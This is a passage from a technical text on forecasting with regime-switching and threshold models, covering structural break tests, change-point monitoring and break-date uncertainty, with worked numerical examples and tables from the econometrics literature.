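The columns are similar, which is impressive because the model doesn't use the official dates. But expected durations are very sensitive to the transition probabilities. Raising $p_{11}$ from 0.92 to 0.95 lengthens the average expansion by almost two years.

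In the 1989 article, Hamilton estimated that a typical recession permanently lowers GNP by 3%. The loss is permanent because the model has no phase of unusually fast growth in which output could catch up.

### One step of the filter

Hamilton's filter updates the probability of each state whenever a new observation arrives. Suppose a forecaster using the estimates in the first column believes that the economy is in an expansion with probability 0.90. Before seeing the next figure, the forecaster allows for a possible switch:

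$$0.92 \times 0.90 + 0.26 \times 0.10 = 0.854$$

GDP then falls at an annual rate of 3%. Under the normal distribution, the likelihood of this figure is proportional to 0.074 in an expansion and 0.752 in a recession. Bayes's rule gives the new probability of an expansion:

$$\frac{0.854 \times 0.074}{0.854 \times 0.074 + 0.146 \times 0.752} \approx 0.37$$

One bad quarter has therefore raised the probability of a recession from 10% to 63%. If GDP falls at the same rate again, the probability rises to 91%. The second fall also raises the probability that the recession had already begun by the first quarter to 89%. Growth of 2.07%, halfway between the two means, would have been equally likely in both states, so it would have provided no evidence about which one the economy was in.

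The forecaster predicts growth by weighting the two means by their probabilities and then moving the result towards the long-run average of 3.42%. After the first bad quarter, the forecast is 2.1% for the next quarter and 3.0% for the same quarter a year later.

Hamilton has published recession probabilities since 2005 without later revising them, and they have tracked the official dates very well. Each probability also uses data from the following quarter and appears about four months after the end of the quarter it describes. This is faster than the official announcements, but four months is about a third of the average recession, which lasts four quarters.

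### The dependence that switching creates

The shocks in this model are independent, but growth is still autocorrelated because the states persist. Let q be the long-run share of time in state 1, which equals $(1-p_{22})/(2-p_{11}-p_{22})$, and let $L = p_{11}+p_{22}-1$. If the economy is in state 1 now, the probability that it is in state 1 again h steps later is

$$q + (1-q)L^h$$

The probability that the economy is in state 1 at both dates is q times this. Subtracting $q^2$, the value under independence, leaves $q(1-q)L^h$. Since the two states differ in mean by $m_1-m_2$, the autocovariance of growth is

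$$\gamma(h) = q(1-q)(m_1-m_2)^2L^h$$

If L is close to 1, switches are rare and this approaches the constant that a one-off mean shift adds to sample autocovariances. With the GDP estimates, q is 0.76 and L is 0.66. The autocorrelation is 0.20 at one quarter and only 0.06 at four, because shocks account for 70% of the variance of growth.

Predictability depends on how sure the forecaster is of the current state. One quarter ahead, the best linear forecast from all past growth figures explains 4.9% of the variance. A forecaster who knows the current state can explain 12.9%, or about 0.07 nats under the Gaussian formula, which is only approximate here. The filter's forecast falls between the two. So even if the switching model is exactly right, it can reduce the one-quarter MSFE by at most about 8% relative to the best linear forecast. Four quarters ahead, even a forecaster who knows the current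 state can explain only 1.1% of the variance.

The gains are larger in recessions. If the forecaster knows that the economy is in a recession, the model's one-quarter MSFE is 29% below that of a constant forecast of average growth. In a known expansion it is only 5% lower, because expansions are common and their growth is close to the average. Krolzig (2000), in *Predicting Markov-Switching Vector Autoregressive Processes*, shows more generally that inferring the regime helps most when the current regime is persistent and unusual.

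Krolzig also found a case in which the switching is predictable but does not improve point forecasts. Suppose deviations from the current state's mean follow an AR(1) with persistence $\phi$. The difference between the best forecast and the linear one is then proportional to $L^h-\phi^h$, which is zero when the states and the deviations are equally persistent ($L=\phi$). In that case, the switching and linear models would forecast the same growth rate but could still give different probabilities of a large fall.

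### When persistence switches

The regime can also determine persistence, which changes the predictability profile. Suppose $\phi$ switches between 0.9 and 0.5 and each regime continues with probability 0.98, so regimes last 50 periods on average. If the mean is zero, the best five-step forecast multiplies the current value by 0.55 in the persistent regime and by 0.05 in the other. If the regimes were permanent, the multipliers would be 0.59 and 0.03, so a small risk of switching changes the forecasts only slightly.

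A forecaster who has seen both regimes before can change multipliers as soon as the switch becomes clear. The forecaster does not need to re-estimate them, because data from earlier episodes already show how fast shocks fade in each regime.

A rough calculation suggests that after persistence falls from 0.9 to 0.5, the filter still needs about 15 observations to give the new regime a higher probability than the old one. That is almost a third of the regime's expected duration. Shifts in the mean can be much easier to detect, as in the example of the two bad quarters of GDP growth.

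### Threshold models

In a threshold model, an observed variable determines the regime. The best-known version is the self-exciting threshold autoregression (SETAR), which changes its parameters when a past value of the series crosses a threshold. For example, economic growth could follow one autoregression when its past value was above zero and another when it was below zero.

The forecaster then knows the current regime exactly, provided that the model and the threshold are right. This certainty can be a weakness if growth figures are noisy. A change in growth from +0.1% to −0.1% would switch the threshold model from one regime to the other. In the filter example, if growth had been +0.1% instead of −3%, the probability of an expansion would have been 70%, and with growth of −0.1% it would have been 68%. Hamilton discusses a compromise, the smooth transition model, in which the parameters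 change gradually as the observed variable rises. But these models usually rely on a single past value, whereas the filter can use the whole history of growth.

The two kinds of model also differ in what can cause a switch. In Hamilton's model, a large negative shock is evidence of a recession but can't cause one. In a SETAR model, the same shock can push the series across the threshold and start a new regime. Forecasting several steps ahead with a SETAR model therefore requires simulating many possible paths. When Krolzig did this, a few of the forecasts exploded at long horizons.

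### Why good fits often forecast badly

Switching models usually describe the past well, but their forecasting record is poor. Clements and Krolzig (1998), in *A comparison of the forecast performance of Markov-switching and threshold autoregressive models*, tested both kinds of model on postwar US GNP. According to Krolzig, they found no consistent ranking of the switching, threshold and linear models, and attributed this to instability in the two-regime models.

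In his own test, Krolzig estimated Hamilton's model on data up to the end of 1984 and then forecast growth from 1985 to mid-1996. The linear autoregression did best overall, by a small margin. He also simulated 1,000 series from Hamilton's model, so that the series did switch between regimes and the switching process never changed. The table gives the standard deviation of the forecast errors in these simulations.

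| Forecast | 1 quarter ahead | 2 quarters | 12 quarters |
|---|---|---|---|
| True model with known parameters | 0.98 | 1.02 | 1.06 |
| Estimated switching model | 1.01 | 1.05 | 1.07 |
| Linear autoregression | 1.03 | 1.07 | 1.07 |
| Threshold model | 1.06 | 1.10 | 1.08 |

A forecaster who knew the switching model's parameters would cut the one-quarter-ahead MSFE by about 10% relative to the autoregression. Estimating the parameters reduces the gain to about 4%. At twelve quarters, the estimated switching model has no advantage. These gains are so small that we should not expect to detect them reliably in 46 quarters of real data, even if the model is right.

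For exchange rates, Dacco and Satchell showed in *Why do regime-switching models forecast so badly?* (1999) that forecasts based on the true switching model can have a higher MSFE than a random walk. Since the true conditional mean minimises the MSFE, this result can only apply to forecasts that depart from it, for example by committing to one regime and sometimes choosing the wrong one.

Suppose a forecaster always predicts the mean of whichever regime seems more likely and picks the wrong regime a fraction e of the time. The MSFE is

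$$\sigma^2 + e(m_1-m_2)^2$$

A constant forecast of the overall mean has an MSFE of $\sigma^2+q(1-q)(m_1-m_2)^2$, so choosing a regime helps only if the error rate e is below $q(1-q)$, which is 18% with the GDP estimates. A forecaster who always knows the current state and predicts that it will continue is wrong 12% of the time. If the forecaster instead misjudges the current state at random in more than about 8% of quarters, these forecasts become worse than the constant. Weighting the regimes by their correct probabilities avoids this problem, but it requires good estimates of those probabilities.

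*What Causes The Forecasting Failure of Markov-Switching Models?* splits forecast errors into four components in simulations and finds that misclassifying future regimes contributes the most. In the GDP example, likewise, unpredictable switches add 2.6 to the one-quarter MSFE, while uncertainty about the current state adds at most 1.3. Better estimates of the current state can therefore remove only the smaller part of the error caused by switching.

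Past regimes may also fail to recur in the same form. Krolzig reports that models needed a third regime and a regime-dependent variance to describe the business cycle adequately once the data extended beyond 1984. He estimated a model of output and employment with regimes for recession, normal growth and rapid growth after recessions. The rapid-growth regime never appeared after 1985, so the pattern of switching itself seems to have undergone a structural break.

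Krolzig's three-regime models forecast the period from the 1990–91 recession onwards much better than linear models did. This fits his theory that the gains are largest in unusual regimes, but the evidence comes from a single recession, which he chose because he expected the models to do well there.

### Using observations from other regimes

A standard switching forecast estimates each regime's mean mostly from observations that probably belong to that regime. Boot and Pick (2014), in *Optimal forecasts from Markov switching models*, asked how much weight to give each past observation to minimise the mean squared forecast error (MSFE).

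Even if the forecaster knows all the past regimes and the next one, observations from the other regime should get some weight. They add bias but reduce the variance of the estimate, as old data do after a single break. If only 5 of 50 observations come from the regime being forecast and the regimes' means differ by one standard deviation of the shocks, weighting the other observations optimally lowers the MSFE by 2.7%. If the means differ by two standard deviations, the gain is only 0.8%. The gain disappears in large samples, because the regime's own observations are then sufficient.

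Uncertainty about the states changes this result. Standard estimates mix the regimes, because an observation with a 70% probability of coming from a recession also counts partly towards the expansion mean. Boot and Pick's weights correct for this by separating the regimes more sharply. In their calculations with 100 observations and means three standard deviations apart, the correction reduced the MSFE by up to 11%, and the advantage remains in large samples.

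They then forecast US GNP growth for 124 quarters, re-estimating the models each quarter and selecting one by its past performance. The selected model always had three regimes. The table shows its MSFE relative to that of a linear autoregression selected in the same way. The second column of results uses weights that allow for uncertainty about the states.

| Period | Standard switching forecast | With optimal weights | Average probability of the middle regime |
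|---|---|---|---|
| 1983–1993 | 0.85 | 0.76 | 0.65 |
| 1993–2003 | 1.09 | 1.08 | 0.83 |
| 2003–2014 | 1.02 | 0.99 | 0.84 |
| Whole period | 1.00 | 0.96 | |

The switching forecasts were significantly better in the first decade but worse in the second. Over the whole period, optimal weights reduced the MSFE by 4% relative to the autoregression, but this reduction was not statistically significant. The improvement over the standard switching forecast was also 4% and was significant, because the two switching forecasts have similar errors, which makes a difference in their accuracy easier to detect.

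Boot and Pick attribute the weaker results after 1993 to the middle regime. Its mean lies between those of the other two regimes, so the biases from using their observations tend to cancel. The best forecast can then weight all observations almost equally, much as a linear model does. *Forecasting with Markov switching models* (2015) argues that switching models have a poor reputation largely because many test periods were dominated by the Great Moderation, when growth was unusually steady. This is plausible for 1993–2003. But the last period included the severe recession of 2008–09, and the standard switching forecast still did slightly worse than the linear one.

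Cavicchioli (2024), in *Forecasting Markov switching vector autoregressions*, extended the optimal weights to models of several variables and also found that forecasts using them were more accurate than traditional switching forecasts.

### Regimes that never return

Hamilton's model assumes that future regimes will be ones the forecaster has already seen, and that the probabilities of switching between them will stay the same. This is reasonable for recessions but not for a permanent change in technology or policy. Hamilton describes an alternative by Siddhartha Chib, in which each regime eventually gives way to a new one and never returns. He notes that it isn't clear how to forecast with Chib's model, because it does not determine what regimes after the end of the sample will look like.

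*Forecasting Time Series Subject to Multiple Structural Breaks* (Pesaran, Pettenuzzo and Timmermann, 2004) assumes that regimes differ but resemble one another. In its hierarchical model, each regime's parameters are drawn from a common distribution, which the forecaster estimates from past regimes. The forecaster also uses the durations of past regimes to estimate how soon the next break may come. The forecast averages over the possibilities that the current regime continues and that one or more breaks occur before the target date. It also allows for uncertainty about the common distribution.

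Suppose regime means have an average of 5 and a standard deviation of 3, and shocks have a standard deviation of 1. The current mean is 8, and a break occurs with probability 0.02 each period. The table compares forecasts that allow for new breaks with forecasts that assume the current regime will last.

| | 1 step ahead | 12 steps ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of at least one break | 2% | 22% |
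| Forecast assuming no break | 8.00 | 8.00 |
| Forecast allowing for breaks | 7.94 | 7.35 |
| Standard deviation assuming no break | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Standard deviation allowing for breaks | 1.16 | 2.11 |

Allowing for breaks makes little difference one step ahead. Twelve steps ahead, it lowers the MSFE by about 9%, and it matters much more for probabilistic forecasts. A forecaster who ignores breaks uses a normal distribution that is far too narrow, and loses about 1.2 nats per forecast relative to a normal distribution with the right mean and variance.

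Pesaran and colleagues applied their method to US Treasury bill rates. It forecast better out of sample than methods that ignored breaks, particularly at long horizons. We would expect this if breaks continued to occur, since a long horizon leaves more time for one. The advantage should be smaller for a series whose breaks have stopped, because the method would still allow for new ones.

### What a handful of past regimes can teach

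Even a long series may contain only a few regimes. The United States had ten recessions between 1948 and 2001. If they lasted 4.5 quarters on average, we have about 45 quarters to estimate the probability that a recession continues. An estimate of 0.78 then has a 95% interval of roughly 0.66 to 0.90, which corresponds to expected durations between three and ten quarters. This assumes the recession dates are known, so the true uncertainty is larger.

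The problem is worse for breaks that happen once in a generation. Suppose a forecaster has seen five complete regimes with an average duration of 50 periods. If the chance of a break is constant, the 95% interval for the true average runs from about 24 to 154 periods. If the five regimes' means have a standard deviation of 3, the interval for the true standard deviation runs from about 1.8 to 8.6. The forecaster therefore knows little about how large the next break could be, even if the next regime comes from the same distribution as the first five.

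Yet five regimes can provide a useful first guess about predictability. Suppose their persistences were 0.5, 0.6, 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9. Immediately after a new break, the forecaster can guess that persistence is about 0.7, with a standard error of 0.17. An estimate based only on the new regime would need about 17 observations to be equally precise. If the past values had been closer together, with a standard deviation of 0.05, it would need about 170 observations to match the guess.

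These figures depend on the new regime being similar to the old ones. If a new policy pushes persistence down to 0.1, the first guess will be far off and will bias the estimate until enough new data accumulate. A forecaster can guard against this by assuming a distribution wider than the spread across the five regimes, but the first guess is then worth fewer observations.

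## Detecting and dating a change in dependence

Most standard tests for a structural break check whether the coefficients of a regression have changed. They differ mainly in how much the forecaster must already know about when the break occurred.

### Known and unknown dates

Sometimes a forecaster suspects a particular date, such as the start of a new monetary policy. Gregory Chow's test from 1960 then requires three regressions: one on the whole sample, one on the data before the date and one on the data after it. With k coefficients, n observations and sums of squared residuals $S$, $S_1$ and $S_2$, the Chow statistic is

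$$F = \frac{(S - S_1 - S_2)/k}{(S_1 + S_2)/(n - 2k)}$$

The numerator of the F statistic measures how much splitting the sample improves the fit, per extra coefficient, and the denominator estimates the error variance. With one extra coefficient and a large sample, an F above 3.84 is significant at the 5% level.

An AR(1) with a known mean of zero has persistence $\phi = 0.9$ for 50 observations and $\phi = 0.5$ for the next 50. The difference between the two estimates of $\phi$ has a standard error of about 0.137, so a true difference of 0.4 gives an F of around 8.5. The Chow test detects this break about 83% of the time.

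If the date is unknown, the forecaster can compute F at every candidate date and take the largest value. Andrews (1993), in *Tests for Parameter Instability and Structural Change With Unknown Change Point*, studied tests of this kind. The largest of many F statistics will often be high by chance. If there is no break and the search covers the middle 70% of the sample, the maximum exceeds 3.84 about 40% of the time. The usual theory also fails because the break date is not a parameter of the model when there is no break, a problem that Zivot (2003), in *Lectures on Structural Change*, attributes to Davies.

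When the break date is unknown, the correct 5% critical value for one coefficient is 8.68, according to Andrews's 2003 correction, published under the same title. Its square root is the 2.95 that Stock gives for the t-statistic. For ten coefficients, the critical value is 27.1, compared with 18.3 when the date is known. In the example, the expected F of 8.5 is just below the critical value of 8.68, and the chance of detecting the break falls from 83% with a known date to about half.

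### Recent breaks and false rejections

Andrews recommends leaving the first and last 15% of the sample out of the search, because estimates from very short segments are unreliable. This excludes the most recent breaks, which matter most to forecasters. If a break follows 100 observations from the old regime, the search can include it only after 18 more observations. For the fall in persistence, F at the true date has an even chance of exceeding 8.68 only after about 45 post-break observations.

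Hansen describes another test by Andrews for breaks near the end of the sample. It computes a statistic from the errors in the last few observations and compares it with the same statistic for every earlier stretch of equal length. If fewer than 5% of the earlier stretches have a statistic as large, the test rejects stability. Hansen applied it to forecasts of US GDP, using the last 12 quarters of data up to 2011. For forecasts three quarters ahead, the p-value was 0.02, but it was 0.29 in a version that allows for correlation between the errors. He concluded there was no evidence of recent instability.

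A test based on the largest F can also reject the hypothesis of no break too often. Hansen tested seven coefficients of a GDP forecasting equation on quarterly data from 1960 to 2011 and obtained a p-value of 0.008. He then recalculated the p-value using simulated data with no break, keeping the actual predictors fixed and drawing new errors with the same pattern of variances. It rose to 0.106. Part of the difference comes from the small sample, and part can come from changes in the predictors, which the standard critical values do not allow for. When Hansen tested the variance of the errors instead, the evidence for a break was strong with either method.

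### Several breaks

A search for one break can miss two that offset each other. Suppose a series of 90 independent observations has a mean that rises by one standard deviation after the first third and falls back after the second. Splitting the sample at both dates reduces the sum of squared residuals by 20 times the error variance, but the best single split reduces it by only 5 times. The F statistic for that single split is about 4, far below the critical value of 8.68.

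In 1998, Jushan Bai and Pierre Perron developed the standard method for several breaks. For a given number of breaks, it chooses the set of dates that minimises the total sum of squared residuals. In a sample of 200 observations, there are about 1.3 million ways to place three breaks and 2.5 billion ways to place five. *Computation and analysis of multiple structural change models* (Bai and Perron, 2003) presents an algorithm that avoids trying them all.

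The algorithm first computes the sum of squared residuals for each of the about 20,000 possible segments. It then finds the best single break for the data up to each date. To find the best two breaks up to some date, it tries each possible position for the last break and adds the final segment's sum of squared residuals to the lowest one-break total for the data before it. It repeats this step for each further break without running new regressions.

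The forecaster must also set a minimum segment length. Without one, the method could choose segments with as few observations as coefficients and fit them perfectly. Kim, Qu and Perron (2026), in *sysbreak*, recommend between 10% and 20% of the sample for their version of the method, which handles several series at once. A minimum of 15% allows at most five breaks. In a sample of 200, it also makes the estimated last regime at least 30 observations long, even if the true one has only ten.

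Adding a break never worsens the fit, so fit alone can't determine the number of breaks. One approach tests for a first break, then for a second, and continues until another break doesn't significantly improve the fit. This can stop too early when breaks offset each other. Another test therefore compares no breaks with any number up to a chosen maximum, after rescaling the statistics to make them comparable across different numbers of breaks. Criteria that penalize extra breaks, such as the BIC, are an alternative, but they can find false breaks in series with long memory.

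Forecasters may care only about the latest break. Hansen suggests testing the full sample, splitting it if the test rejects, and then repeating this on the later part.

### Monitoring data as they arrive

The methods so far apply to a fixed sample. When new data keep arriving, the forecaster has to decide after each observation whether to raise an alarm. A simple approach is to add up the model's one-step forecast errors. While the model holds, positive and negative errors roughly cancel. After a location shift, most errors have the same sign and the sum drifts away from zero. Brown, Durbin and Evans proposed a test of this kind, CUSUM, in 1975. The forecaster concludes that the model has changed when the sum leaves a band around zero.

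Summing the errors is a poor way to detect a change in persistence alone, because the errors still average zero. Zivot notes that the CUSUM test essentially detects only changes in the intercept. A related test sums the squared errors and can detect changes in variance.

### Tests aimed at dependence

Forecasters can detect a change in persistence by multiplying each error by the previous value of the series and keeping a running total of the products. In the earlier example, the persistence of an AR(1) falls from 0.9 to 0.5 halfway through a long sample, and an AR(1) fitted to the whole sample has a coefficient of about 0.82. That is too low for the first half, so errors there tend to have the same sign as the previous value, and the products average 0.43. It is too high for the second half, where the products average −0.43. The running total therefore climbs until the break and then falls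 back to zero, while the errors themselves average zero throughout.

Zivot's lectures cover tests based on such sums, Nyblom's for all coefficients together and Hansen's for one at a time. In a simulated regression whose slope changed from 1 to 3, Hansen's statistic for the slope was 5.11, against a 5% critical value of 0.47. But the statistic for the intercept was also significant, at 0.59, although the intercept had not changed. These tests can suggest what kind of break occurred, but a large break in one coefficient can affect the statistics for the others.

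The reverse error is more worrying here. A neglected mean shift raises estimated persistence, so a forecaster who tests only $\phi$ while holding the intercept constant may report a change in persistence that never happened. Letting both parameters change avoids this error but raises the critical value for an unknown break date from 8.68 to 11.72. In his 2001 study of US labor productivity, Hansen also tested the error variance separately from the autoregressive coefficients. The separate test is useful because a change in the variance alone leaves the long-run profile unchanged.

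Kim and colleagues' software similarly tests whether the coefficients, the variances or the correlations between errors changed at each break. In a model of inflation in four countries, the tests detect changes in coefficients and variances in 1983 and 1991, and in variances and correlations in 1999. In another example, past house prices help predict US output only after a break in the 1980s. The estimated date of that break is 1982 if all coefficients can change and 1985 if only those on house prices can.

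A test can still miss a change in dependence if the model has too few lags. In Catt's monthly example, the seasonal coefficient falls but the correlation between neighbouring months hardly changes, so an AR(1) would have nearly the same coefficient before and after the fall.

Testing many lags brings its own difficulties. Gupta and Seo (2025), in *Optimal Break Tests for Large Linear Time Series Models*, develop tests for models whose number of coefficients p grows with the sample, including autoregressions with infinitely many lags. At each candidate date they compute a Wald statistic W, which is similar to kF, and standardise it:

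$$\frac{W - p}{\sqrt{2p}}$$

Without a break, W averages about p, the number of coefficients, and has a variance of about 2p, so the standardised statistic (W − p)/√(2p) is roughly normal. The test then averages over dates, giving more weight to large values. Many changes individually too small to detect can add up to a significant result. But if a single coefficient changes and adds 10 to W, the standardised statistic rises by 5 with two coefficients and by only 1 with fifty.

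Gupta and Seo found that a complicated form of dependence in the data can badly distort the rate of false rejections when there are many coefficients. Their corrected test controlled this rate in simulations and still had high power. In an application to oil prices and economic output, the corrections could change the conclusion.

All these tests apply to linear relations, or at least to relations that a long regression can approximate, but a joint distribution can also change in other ways. Kim and colleagues mention an R package, ecp, which looks for changes in the distribution of several variables without assuming a regression. A forecaster could apply such a test to pairs of values h steps apart. A rejection would not show that predictability had changed, because a mean shift changes the joint distribution of the pairs but not their mutual information. The pairs also overlap, so a test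 that assumes independent observations would give too many false alarms.

In the rainy town, the break changes the chance of a repeat but not the share of wet days. The forecaster can solve the problem simply by recording whether each day repeats the weather of the day before. The change in dependence is then a shift in the mean of this new series, and any test for a mean shift can detect it.

### How long detection takes

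A monitor can detect a break fastest if the forecaster knows both the old model and the new one. Polunchenko, Sokolov and Du (2013), in *Quickest Change-Point Detection*, survey the theory of this case. An efficient monitor adds up the difference between the two models' log losses:

$$C_t = \max\left(0,\; C_{t-1} + L_t^{\text{old}} - L_t^{\text{new}}\right)$$

The detector raises an alarm when the running total $C_t$ exceeds a threshold. Before the break, the old model usually has the lower loss, so the total keeps returning to zero. After the break, the new model has the lower loss on average, so the total climbs. Stopping the total at zero prevents a long stable period from building up a large negative balance that evidence for a break would first have to cancel.

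A lower threshold gives faster alarms but more false ones. Pollak's *Optimal Detection of a Change in Distribution* minimises the average delay while keeping the average time to a false alarm above a chosen limit. Mei's *Sequential Change-Point Detection When Unknown Parameters Are Present in the Pre-Change Distribution* (2006) considers the reverse problem, in which the forecaster chooses an acceptable delay and minimises the frequency of false alarms.

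There is a limit to how fast any monitor can be, which goes back to Lorden (1971), in *Procedures for reacting to a change in distribution*. If false alarms occur on average once every B observations, the smallest achievable delay is roughly

$$\frac{\ln B}{D}$$

where D is the average information gained per observation after the break, in nats. This is the old model's average log loss minus the new model's. For a mean shift of $\delta$ standard deviations in independent Gaussian data, D is $\delta^2/2$. For a change in persistence from $\phi_0$ to $\phi_1$ in an AR(1) with shock variance 1, it is $(\phi_1-\phi_0)^2V/2$, where V is the variance of the series after the break.

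When persistence falls from 0.9 to 0.5, D is 0.16 × 1.33 / 2 ≈ 0.107 nats per observation. With one false alarm per 1,000 observations, the delay is 6.91/0.107, or about 65 observations. A mean shift of one standard deviation gives a D of 0.5 nats and a delay of about 14 observations. The table shows the delay for different breaks and false-alarm tolerances.

| Break | Nats per observation | Delay, B = 100 | Delay, B = 1,000 | Delay, B = 10,000 |
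|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean shifts by 1 standard deviation | 0.500 | 9 | 14 | 18 |
| Mean shifts by 0.5 standard deviations | 0.125 | 37 | 55 | 74 |
| Persistence rises from 0.5 to 0.9 | 0.421 | 11 | 16 | 22 |
| Persistence falls from 0.9 to 0.5 | 0.107 | 43 | 65 | 86 |
| Persistence falls from 0.9 to 0.7 | 0.039 | 117 | 176 | 235 |
| Repeat probability falls from 0.8 to 0.6 | 0.105 | 44 | 66 | 88 |

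In quarterly data, 65 observations span more than 16 years. A forecaster who accepts a false alarm every 25 years (B = 100) would still wait almost 11 years on average to detect the change. A rise in persistence is much easier to detect than an equal fall, because after a rise the series moves further from its mean and the old model makes larger errors.

The formula is an approximation that becomes accurate when false alarms are very rare. For the mean shift of one standard deviation, a more precise calculation gives a delay of 10 or 11 observations instead of 14. For the autoregressions, the formula also assumes that the series has already settled into its new range. Allowing for the transition shortens the delay after the fall to about 61 observations and lengthens it after the rise to about 20.

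The delay before the alarm is inversely proportional to the old model's extra loss per forecast and does not depend on how much predictability the break removes. The total extra loss before the alarm is therefore about the same for every break, 6.9 nats when B is 1,000. But a mild error lasts for years, much longer than a severe one, and during that time the forecaster is also badly wrong about which horizons are predictable.

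The switching filter described earlier needed only about 15 observations to detect the same fall in persistence. It needs much less evidence than a monitor with one false alarm per 1,000 observations, because its assumed switching rate is one per 50 observations and the new regime only has to be more likely than the old one.

Forecasters rarely know the new model in advance. If the monitor is designed for a fall to 0.7 but persistence falls to 0.5, the monitor gains 0.08 nats per observation and the delay grows from 65 to about 86 observations. Overestimating the fall is worse. If the monitor is designed for a fall to 0.5 but persistence falls only to 0.8, the old model still forecasts better than the assumed new one. The total then tends to return to zero, and the monitor will probably miss the break for a very long time. Running several monitors with different assumptions reduces this risk,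 but each one adds false alarms unless the forecaster raises the thresholds.

### Uncertainty about the date

Even after detecting a break, a forecaster may not know when it happened. The usual estimate is the date that minimizes the sum of squared residuals. Suppose the mean shifts by $\delta$ and the errors have variance $\sigma^2$. Moving the estimated date $s$ observations away from the true one worsens the fit by about $s\delta^2$ on average, but chance can change the fit by around $2\delta\sigma\sqrt{s}$. The two are equal when $s$ is $4\sigma^2/\delta^2$, which is 4 observations for a shift of one standard deviation and 25 for a shift of 0.4. Only observations near the break help locate it, so adding data from well before or after it does not improve the estimate.

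The standard 95% confidence interval, which Bai derived in 1997, extends $11\sigma^2/\delta^2$ observations on either side of the estimate. A shift of one standard deviation gives an interval of plus or minus 11 observations. For the fall in persistence from 0.9 to 0.5, the interval is lopsided, running from about 50 observations before the estimated date to 13 after it, because each observation from the new, less variable regime provides less information about $\phi$.

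These intervals are too narrow for modest breaks. In *Confidence Sets for the Date of a Single Break* (working paper 2004, published 2007), Elliott and Müller trace the problem to Bai's assumption that the break is so large that any reasonable test will detect it, leaving only its exact date in doubt. When the existence of the break is itself uncertain, the estimated date can be far from the true one, and the estimated size is also unreliable.

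Elliott and Müller instead build a confidence set for the break date by inverting a test. For each candidate date, they fit a model with a break there and test for another break before or after it. If the candidate is wrong, the true break is in one of the two parts, so the test tends to reject the candidate. The confidence set contains every date that the test does not reject.

The table shows their simulations for a mean shift in the middle of 100 independent observations. Coverage is the share of simulations in which a nominal 95% interval or set contained the true date.

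| Size of shift (standard deviations) | Chance of detecting a break | Standard interval: coverage | Standard interval: length | Elliott–Müller set: coverage | Elliott–Müller set: length |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 43% | 70% | 54 | 95% | 78 |
| 0.8 | 95% | 89% | 32 | 95% | 42 |
| 1.2 | 100% | 94% | 16 | 95% | 22 |
| 1.6 | 100% | 96% | 10 | 95% | 15 |

For the smallest shift, the reliable set contains 78 of the 100 possible dates, so the data give almost no information about when the break occurred. Elliott and Müller note that breaks about this hard to detect would produce a mix of test results like the one Stock and Watson found for US macroeconomic series. For quarterly GDP growth, they calculate that the standard interval becomes fairly accurate only when annual growth changes by more than 3.5 percentage points. The productivity slowdown of the 1970s, though important, was far smaller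 than that.

The sets their method produces are longer than the standard intervals even when those intervals are accurate. The sets can also have gaps, and they can be empty if the series has several large breaks.

Hansen's GDP example shows how much the choice of method can matter. He dates the fall in the error variance to the third quarter of 1983. The standard 90% interval covers only the quarters on either side of that date, but Elliott and Müller's set runs from late 1980 to late 1993. For the coefficients of the forecasting equation, the estimated date is late 1980, and the standard interval runs from 1979 to 1982. Elliott and Müller's set starts in 1981, after the estimated date, and continues to 2011. That is strange if there was a real break around 1980, but unsurprising if there was no break. Hansen says it's unclear whether Elliott and Müller's sets are too wide, and recommends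 calculating them alongside the standard intervals.

A forecaster who uses an estimated date to choose data should account for this uncertainty. But some breaks are too small for the date to matter much. In a later paper, Boot and Pick test directly whether modelling a break would improve forecasts, and their test works even when the date is very uncertain. They find that breaks relevant to forecasting are much rarer across many macroeconomic series than standard tests suggest.

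### A probability for each date

Bayesian methods can represent uncertainty about when a break occurred by giving each possible date a probability. *Bayesian Indicator-Saturated Regression* (Konrad, Vashold and Crespo Cuaresma, 2026) uses a regression that includes a possible level shift at almost every date. Each shift is either exactly zero or drawn from a distribution that makes very small shifts unlikely. The method estimates the probability that each shift is not zero.

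Shifts at neighbouring dates are almost indistinguishable, so the method usually cannot identify the exact date of a break. Konrad and colleagues show that with enough data it can identify a window around the break. Suppose three neighbouring months have shift probabilities of 0.25, 0.40 and 0.25. No month reaches 0.5, but a shift somewhere in the three months is very likely. Reporting the whole window gives more information than choosing the middle month, and it reveals breaks that took several months.

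The assumption that small shifts are unlikely is important because there are so many candidate dates. Under a more conventional assumption, evidence against a false break builds up slowly as the sample grows, and the method accepts some false breaks. But one setting gives a real shift less than a 5% prior probability of being smaller than one standard deviation of the errors. This seems too strict for macroeconomic data, where smaller shifts can matter.

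In simulations, the method did better than comparable non-Bayesian ones when breaks were numerous or close together. Konrad and colleagues applied it to emissions from European road transport and found policy effects that an earlier study had missed. But they looked for shifts in level. To find changes in persistence, a forecaster would have to multiply the step variables by the previous value of the series, and their simulations do not cover this.

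### Monitoring the profile itself

Catt suggests monitoring the predictability profile for early signs of structural change, but has not tested the idea. It would let the forecaster track the quantity of interest directly, without specifying what the new process might look like.

Suppose a forecaster monitors dependence by re-estimating one-step predictability after every observation, using the Gaussian formula and the latest 120 observations. With $\phi = 0.9$, the true value is 0.83 nats and the estimate has a standard error of about 0.19. An alarm set two standard errors below the true value would sound when the estimate fell to 0.45 nats. By a rough calculation, it would give false alarms at least about once in 1,000 observations.

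If persistence then falls to 0.5, the window mixes both regimes for the next 120 observations. The more variable old regime dominates the estimate, which reaches 0.45 nats only when about 78 of the 120 observations come from the new regime. A monitor designed for exactly this break needs 65 observations. The profile monitor is somewhat slower, but its performance is respectable given that it can be used without knowing the new persistence. However, a forecaster could do equally well by monitoring $\phi$, because the profile of a Gaussian AR(1) depends only on $\phi$.

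The profile would be more useful when the dependence is nonlinear. Catt compared his estimator of mutual information with the absolute autocorrelation on simulated series with known mutual information. For Gaussian linear series, both tracked the true values about equally well, with correlations of 0.75 and 0.74. When he transformed the series nonlinearly, the correlations were 0.67 for his estimator and 0.52 for the autocorrelation. This suggests that a profile monitor could detect some changes that a linear one would miss, although Catt's simulations did not include breaks.

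A profile monitor could also mistake a shift in the mean for a change in dependence. For the shifted white noise, the estimate would rise while the window contained data from both sides of the shift, then return to zero. The alarm would correctly indicate a break, but the forecaster would wrongly conclude that the series had become more predictable. Subtracting a separate mean from the data on each side of the suspected shift would help, if the forecaster can find its date.

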